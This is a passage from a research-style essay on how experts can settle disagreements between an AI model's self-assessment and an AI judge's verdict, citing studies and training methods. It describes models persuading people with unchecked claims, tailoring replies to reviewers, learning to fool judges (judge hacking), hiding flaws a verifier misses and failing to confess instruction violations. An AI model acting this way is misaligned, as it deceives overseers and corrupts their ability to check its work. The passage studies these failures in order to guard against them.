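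Models have become more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders discuss British policy questions with members of the public. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

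The number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were true. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. People mostly could not tell which claims were false, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up.

These were opinions about policy, which have no answer key, and the participants weren't specialists. Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later, but that helps little in a dispute, because the expert decides right after reading the arguments.

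Adding an opposing critic doesn't remove the problem, because critics can mislead too. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to find bugs in code sometimes described bugs that weren't there, just as the trained critics in the previous section invented quotations. An expert who hears from both sides may have to check the claims of both because neither is reliable.

Models that optimize for an appeal process could learn to tailor their replies to the reader, as an example from scientific peer review shows. In peer review, authors can reply to criticisms, and reviewers may then change their assessment. He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained a model to write these replies by first working out the reviewer's attitude, main concern and expertise. To keep the model from making up results, they excluded criticisms that called for new experiments, so it mostly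 practiced persuasion. Its replies scored 18.3% higher than the original model's on automated measures, but a reply can score well on those even if the reviewer was right. A developer can make such tailoring harder by giving the producer only the objection, with no information about the expert who will read the reply.

### What to show the expert, and when

These risks depend partly on how the expert receives the defense. A developer should always show an objection next to it, because one-sided advocacy made people more confident but no more accurate. The developer should also keep the defense short. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI systems to about 50 words per message and slowed them to human typing speed, the systems made only about 12 claims per conversation and lost their advantage over debaters with extra coaching. The study limited length and speed together, so it isn't clear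 which mattered more. Even then, the systems were as persuasive as those debaters, who shifted opinions by nearly ten points.

A length limit works best along with a requirement that every claim be something the expert can check. For the tree program, the whole exchange would fit in a small table:

| | Claim | How to check it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objection | For n = 3 and s = 3 the program prints a tree, but the smallest possible total is 5 | Run the program and add up the counts in the flattest tree | The claim is true |
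| Reply | Contests ask only for totals that some tree can reach | Read the sample inputs | The claim is false, since one sample asks for a total of 42 with four points |

The producer made this reply in its debate, and in this form an expert could refute it in seconds.

Timing also matters. According to Zhang and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on faulty AI advice when the software made them think before using the advice than when it only gave explanations. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model's explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

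*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes reviewers who judged whether patients' records met the requirements of clinical trials. Each reviewer first gave a verdict independently. If it differed from a reference verdict, the reviewer saw that verdict and the reasons for it, then chose to revise their own verdict, stand by it or call the case ambiguous, with a one-line reason. The instructions said that standing by their own verdict was acceptable and not an error to correct. This instruction is worth copying, because an expert who receives a case again may otherwise assume that their first verdict was wrong.

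The blind review described earlier already has the expert give one verdict before seeing the two claims and another afterward. A developer could fit the producer's reply into it as follows:

1. The expert records a first verdict and a confidence, without knowing that anyone disagrees about the answer.
2. The expert sees the objection and the reply together. Each makes one claim in at most 50 words and explains how to check it.
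3. The expert carries out the checks and records a second verdict, along with the check that decided it.
4. If the verdict has changed but no check supports the change, a second expert starts the case from the beginning.

Comparing the first verdict with the second provides most of the information about whether the defense helped. If experts change right verdicts to wrong ones about as often as the reverse, as people did after a one-sided defense, the developer should drop the defense and keep only the objection. The expert can also skip the defense when the first verdict rests on an input that makes the program fail, since no argument can change that result.

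### Counting only the checks that pass

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the person gives the producer's arguments no weight until they have been checked. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier tests the claims of a far more powerful prover by asking questions the prover can't predict.

In their version, a language model claims that an answer is right and a person has a fixed number of rounds to test it. In each round, the person picks a detail to check and the model supplies what the check requires. Every passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out first. The person may ask the model to clarify something, but the explanation adds no evidence, however convincing it is.

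The guarantee depends on how likely a wrong answer is to pass one check. If that chance is at most *q* in every round, whatever the model does, then

chance of accepting a wrong answer after *m* passed checks ≤ qᵐ

A classic example is checking the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices). Suppose the model claims that A times B equals C. The person picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so its chance of passing five independent tests is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%.

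Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by the person and for models that sometimes fail to answer a fair question properly. Suppose the person gets one check in 20 wrong and the model gives an inadequate response one time in 50. A wrong product could now pass each check up to 52.5% of the time, and all five up to about 4% of the time. A right product passes a single check at least 93% of the time but may pass all five only 70% of the time. Extra checks therefore reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and a tired reviewer is more likely both to accept wrong answers and to reject right ones.

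Random checks save work only when a wrong answer would fail a large share of the possible checks. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule violates one of its 20 requirements, a random check finds the conflict one time in 20. The organizer would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, but only 20 checks to go through the whole list.

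The method happens to suit the tree program. If the program prints a tree for every total it doesn't explicitly rule out, it is wrong on nine of the 31 inputs that have three to five points and a total between 1 and the upper limit. Ten random inputs from that set would expose the fault about 97% of the time. But an expert wouldn't know this in advance, and a program that fails on one input in a million would almost certainly pass ten random tests. Someone would have to establish *q* for each kind of task, which is feasible for schedules and matrix products but probably not for most programs, let alone essays or medical advice.

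There is also no evidence yet that people can carry out such a review reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure only with language models in both roles, on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In a 2020 experiment that they cite, each human judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

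Two parts of the proposal are still useful without the guarantee. An expert can disregard any part of a defense that nobody has checked, so the number of claims and the tone don't matter. The expert should also choose at least some of the checks at random, because a producer's answers can steer the conversation toward the parts of its work that are sound.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have had subject experts decide whether a judge's verdicts were right both with and without the producer's rebuttal. The clinical procedure comes close, but every reviewer who disagreed with the reference verdict saw the arguments for it. Some would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, and how many is unknown because there was no comparison group. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) had criminal investigators rate AI-written defense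 arguments in 50 cases. They gave one system's arguments an average of 4.42 out of 5 and those of a more generic debate system 2.87. These ratings don't show whether the arguments would improve decisions, since a well-made argument can still lead to a worse one.

A suitable trial would start with disputes in which the producer endorsed its answer and the judge rejected it. Slower methods, such as exhaustive tests or several independent experts, would already have established whether the answer was correct. Each expert in the trial would read the answer and the judge's objection and record a verdict. In a randomly chosen set of cases, the expert would then read the producer's reply and decide again. In the remaining cases, the expert would get the same extra time and invitation to reconsider but no reply, because a second look alone might improve the verdict.

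The trial should count false acceptances and false rejections separately, since the producer's defense could reduce one and increase the other without changing overall accuracy. It should also use the producer's real defenses of its own answers, both right and wrong, since a model defending an assigned answer may argue differently.

If experts were right 70% of the time without the reply, about 290 verdicts in each condition would be enough to detect an improvement to 80%. At ten minutes per verdict, both conditions together would take roughly 100 hours of expert time, compared with the 150 hours of human evaluation that Wen and colleagues used. Detecting an improvement to 75% would take about 1,250 verdicts per condition.

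Even if the producer's replies make the expert more accurate, the gain might not justify the time spent reading them. Suppose the expert has 20 hours for 120 disputes, takes ten minutes on each and is right 80% of the time. The expert then settles 96 correctly. If each reply adds two minutes, the expert reaches only 100 disputes, and the developer has to follow the judge in the other 20. If the judge is right in 56% of such disputes, the expert's accuracy would have to rise from 80% to about 85% for 96 disputes to be settled correctly overall.

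## Training the self-assessment and the verdict to agree

Once experts have settled a set of conflicts, a developer can train on the results, either to improve the producer's answers or to make its self-assessments more accurate. The number of conflicts that remain is the wrong measure of success. In the invented example with 1,000 answers, the producer and the judge disagree 228 times and the judge makes 140 mistakes. If the producer learned to predict the judge's verdicts perfectly, the conflicts would disappear, but the producer would agree with all 140 of the judge's mistakes. If it learned to recognize perfectly which of its answers are right, there would be 140 conflicts, and the judge would be wrong in every one.

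Whether conflicts between the model's self-assessment and the judge's verdict are still a useful warning after training depends on whether the training signal comes from the model itself, a judge or an expert.

### Keeping only the answers that the model accepts

The method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 needs no labeled answers:

1. The model answers a question and then checks the answer in a separate query.
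2. The developer discards every case in which the answer and the check contradict each other.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining cases, so that it learns to reproduce both the answers and the checks.
4. The fine-tuned model produces a new set of cases for the next round.

Answers that pass a check are more likely to be right, but the improvement can be small. In the invented example, the producer accepts 900 of its answers, and 760 of those are right, so the filter raises the share of right answers from 80% to 84%. The producer wrongly accepted the other 140, and the training teaches it to repeat both the wrong answers and the wrong assessments.

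Li and colleagues ran three rounds with Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023. GPT-4 scored the answers in the last three rows.

| Task | Consistency | Quality of answers | Accuracy of checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction | 63% → 97% | 67% → 73% | 74% → 83% |
| Changing one number in an equation | 71% → 97% | 44% → 48% | 97% → 96% |
| Factual questions | 80% → 96% | 66% → 68% | 65% → 70% |
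| Writing as a persona | 49% → 98% | 42% → 84% | 82% → 100% |
| Rewriting in a given style | 76% → 94% | 89% → 88% | 75% → 85% |
| Harmless replies to harmful questions | 52% → 83% | 75% → 84% | 86% → 97% |

Accuracy rose on most tasks, though usually much less than agreement. When the researchers trained on all the cases without the filter, average consistency stayed near its original level, so the filter caused the increase.

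A developer shouldn't use consistency to decide when to stop training. On the equation task, answers improved from 44% to 63% in the first round, then fell to 48% by the third, while consistency kept rising from 82% to 97%. A smaller model, Alpaca-7B, became more consistent at rewriting sentences (61% to 82%), but its sentences got slightly worse. Li and colleagues suspect that too many of the cases that passed its filter were still poor.

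### Aligning the rankings

RankAlign, the 2025 method of Rodriguez and colleagues, directly trains for a higher correlation between how likely a model is to write an answer and how readily it accepts that answer. It takes two candidate answers, finds which one the model is more likely to write, and trains the model to accept that one more readily than the other. In its simplest form, the training minimizes

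loss = −log [H / (H + L)]

where *H* is the probability that the model accepts the candidate it is more likely to write, and *L* is the same probability for the other candidate.

The earlier poodle example shows how this can go wrong. That model writes "dog" 50% of the time, "terrier" 20% and "mammal" 1%, and when it checks these answers, it accepts them with probabilities of 90%, 10% and 99%. The loss for "dog" and "terrier" is only 0.11, because the model already ranks them in the same order when writing and checking. For "terrier" and "mammal" the order is reversed and the loss is 2.39, so training strongly pushes the model to be surer that a poodle is a terrier than that it is a mammal.

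RankAlign raised the correlation by 0.32 on average, but it didn't generally make the models more accurate. On questions about categories, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.76 to 0.94. Its answers were about as accurate as before, and its checks were slightly worse at separating true candidates from false ones. On trivia, the share of right answers the same model accepted fell from 64% to 40%. It also became much less likely to produce right answers, which fell from about second place among its possible answers to about tenth, as measured by mean reciprocal rank. The two Llama models' trivia answers changed little.

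This method is a poor choice for anyone who wants to use the model's doubts. A check that always ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them can't flag a mistake the model makes with confidence.

### Moving the answers toward the checks

When checks are more accurate than answers, it makes more sense to train the answers to follow the checks. However, simply comparing the two scores would penalize correct answers that are uncommon. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both correctly name the same event, but a model will write the first far more often.

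Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive a correction from an idealized speaker. This speaker is unsure which answers are right, but never gives one it believes to be wrong when asked for a right answer, and never gives one it believes to be right when asked for a wrong answer. For any candidate answer, it follows that

V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × r

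Here *V* is the probability that the speaker accepts the candidate, *G* is the probability of giving it when asked for a right answer, and *G′* is the probability of giving it when asked for a wrong one. The last term, *r*, compares how readily the speaker uses the candidate's wording in the two situations. The researchers assume *r* is close to 1, though they can't measure it.

Suppose the speaker is 90% sure of both medical terms. Whenever it considers them suitable, it says "heart attack" half the time and "myocardial infarction" 2% of the time. Then *G* is 0.45 for the first and 0.018 for the second, a 25-fold difference. But *G′* is 0.05 for the first and 0.002 for the second, so *G*/*G′* is 9 for both terms, which matches the 9-to-1 odds of a 90% belief.

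The training method, FLORA, takes two answers to the same question and raises the corrected score of the one that the model's check prefers. It also fine-tunes the model on labeled answers and drops pairs in which a label contradicts the check. The table shows how well the corrected score separates right candidates from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, using the better of FLORA's two versions for each model. "Labels only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the labeled answers.

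| Task | Model | AUROC before | Labels only | FLORA | Correlation with checks, before → FLORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following detailed instructions | Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.36 → 0.63 |
| Following detailed instructions | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 → 0.43 |
| Python exercises | Gemma-4-31B | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.22 → 0.76 |
| Python exercises | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.30 → 0.69 |
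| Examples of a category | Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.48 → 0.74 |
| Examples of a category | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.43 → 0.69 |

Agreement and candidate ranking improved in every row, though labels alone did better for Qwen on Python. The checks became more accurate on instructions and Python and slightly less accurate on categories, where the change could be due to chance.

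These results concern a fixed set of candidates, many of them written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any improvement in the answer a model would actually give. The method is still the most promising of the three for preserving warnings, because the checks don't have to imitate the answers. But if a check is wrong and no label corrects it, the producer learns to write what the check wrongly accepts.

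### Rewarding a producer for admitting a flaw

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues brought in a separate verifier. The producer writes a proof and then an assessment of it, with a grade of 0 for a fatal error, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 1 for a complete proof. The verifier grades the same proof. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the flaws named in an assessment exist and justify the grade. The producer's reward is

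R = F × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m]

where *F* is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't, *s* is the verifier's grade, *s′* is the producer's own grade and *m* is the meta-verification score, between 0 and 1. If the format is correct and the meta-verification score is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Producer claims 1 | Producer claims 0.5 | Producer claims 0 |
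| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A producer gets a reward of 0 if it rates a worthless proof as perfect, and 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless. Repairing the proof would raise the reward to 1.00, so the producer has no incentive to write bad proofs just to report that they are bad. Vague or invented criticism can't earn the 0.24, because a meta-verification score of 0 cancels that part of the reward.

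The formula doesn't reward a precise statement of confidence, though. Suppose the producer estimates a 60% chance that the verifier will give its proof a 1 and a 40% chance of a 0. Claiming 1 earns an average of 0.144 for the self-assessment, claiming 0.5 earns 0.12 and claiming 0 earns 0.096, so the producer does best by claiming a perfect proof. With a finer scale and a penalty for the squared difference, it would do best by reporting 0.6.

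The verifier's training included the same check, so it couldn't earn the full reward by inventing flaws. Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's criticisms, trained a meta-verifier on those ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy. The meta-verifier measured that improvement, so an independent reader might have found a smaller one.

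Human experts gave the finished system 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, and credited it with solving five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it hadn't fully solved, the producer typically identified the real gaps in its proofs. Accuracy therefore rose along with honest self-assessment. But these results come from the whole system, including a long search over many candidate proofs, so we can't tell from them how much the self-assessment reward contributed.

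### Rewarding the confession separately

DeepSeek's method adds the grade for the proof and the reward for the self-assessment into a single reward, so training can also favor proofs whose grades are easy to predict. OpenAI's confessions method, published in December 2025, rewards the answer and the confession separately, so the confession can't affect the reward for the answer.

OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5 Thinking with tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. To know how likely a violation is to go unreported, a developer needs the share of violations that the model didn't confess. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. OpenAI describes the improvement from training as modest.

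A model can confess only what it has noticed. If it deliberately exploited a scoring program, it can admit that, but if it doesn't realize that its tree program uses the wrong minimum total, it can't report the error. Confessions are therefore likely to reveal shortcuts more often than honest mistakes.

A model can also become more honest without rewards for individual reports. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared techniques on a collection of models that lie. The best ones were fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. Neither needs a judge's verdict on the disputed answer, so they are less likely to teach the producer to copy the judge.

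### When the producer learns what the judge accepts

DeepSeek's formula compares the producer's grade with the verifier's, which may be wrong. If the verifier gives a flawed proof a perfect grade of 1, a producer that also grades it 1 can get a reward of 1.00, while one that grades it 0 can get at most 0.76. The reward therefore discourages the producer from giving low grades to proofs the verifier accepts, even though these cases are the most useful to an expert.

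At first, honest self-assessments may still earn more reward. If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong proofs and the producer can't predict which ones, admitting a flaw earns an average self-assessment reward of 0.168, while hiding it earns 0.072. But if the producer learns which flaws the verifier misses, it earns the most by admitting only the flaws the verifier catches. Its self-assessments would then look honest whenever the verifier could check them.

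The producer's answers can change in the same way. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the official answer, and that didn't change during training. Wang tried eight judges in 12 pairings and measured accuracy on 200 separate problems. These are some of the results after 150 training steps:

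| Judge | Producer | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts | Minimum share both wrong and accepted, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 17% |

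The last column is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are right. Wang didn't ask the producers for self-assessments. If the producer paired with the 3B judge had assessed all its answers as right, its conflicts would have fallen from 43 per 100 answers to 9, while its wrong answers rose from 67 to 75.

The wrong solutions that the judge accepted looked ordinary. In one, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 8 and Quincy draws 28. The producer worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution.

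As a control, Wang also trained both producers on the official answers. The larger one improved by about five percentage points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even with the official answers, so its declines, but not its flat results, are evidence against the judges.

Accuracy on the training samples was also a misleading sign of learning. It rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, but in the four cases that Wang examined more closely, the producer had mostly become less random. It gave its usual answer more often, and that answer was hardly more accurate than before.

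### A better judge or a wider gap?

A judge can be much more capable than the producer and still be fooled, and in Wang's tests the size of the gap alone did not determine how quickly this happened. Wang compared two pairings in which the one with the larger gap had the weaker judge. The 0.5B producer had a judge six times its size, and the 1.5B producer had one about five times its size. If only the gap mattered, the 0.5B producer should have taken at least as long to learn to fool its judge, but it reached the same level of deception 2.6 times sooner.

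The smaller producer also got more of its wrong answers past its judge. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. At that threshold, the share of the smaller producer's wrong answers that the 3B judge rejected fell from 73.5% to 14%. For the larger producer and the 7B judge, it fell from 78% to 46%.

Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training lost less of their ability to reject wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. With so few pairings, Wang can't formally separate the two explanations. Size alone doesn't predict the loss well, since three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their ability to reject the same producer's wrong answers.

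These experiments used one kind of problem, very small producers, and judges that replied with a single word without reasoning first. They also included no clean test of a judge weaker than its producer, which is where Kenton and colleagues expect the worst exploitation. But rewards also rose as accuracy fell in Kenton and colleagues' larger models when no critic opposed the producer, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

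### Testing on settled cases kept out of training

To check whether training worked, a developer should reserve a set of questions, have each new version of the producer answer them, and have experts or exhaustive tests settle whether the answers are right. Neither the questions nor the verdicts should ever enter training. The judge's acceptance rates from before training can't show whether it worked, because the producer may have learned to exploit the judge since then. Old answers with settled verdicts aren't enough either, because the trained producer will make different mistakes.

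Suppose that a developer does this with 200 answers and compares two ways of training the producer (the numbers are invented):

| | Before training | After method A | After method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts | 46 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 12 | 7 | 24 |
| Accepted wrong answers that the producer doubts | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Both methods reduce conflicts by the same amount. Method A does so by making the producer more accurate. Method B leaves the number of errors unchanged but doubles the number the judge misses, from 12 to 24, and the producer now flags only one of those 24. The experts have to review the agreements as well as the conflicts to see the difference. With 40 wrong answers, that increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the bottom row depends on so few cases that the developer would need more hard questions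 to measure it well.

A second judge that plays no part in training is cheaper than expert review and can warn of problems between reviews. Wang showed a Llama judge some of the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges during training. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges partly fooled it too. If the training judge's acceptance rate rises much faster than the second judge's, the developer should stop training and have experts look at the answers. If both rates rise together, the developer still needs the experts, because the producer may have learned to make mistakes that both judges miss.

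During training, the developer can use a separate set of settled cases to correct the reward. If an expert finds a fatal flaw in a proof that the verifier graded 1, the developer can change the grade to 0 before calculating the producer's reward. A producer that admitted the flaw then gets 0.24 instead of 0.76, and one that called the proof perfect gets 0 instead of 1.00.
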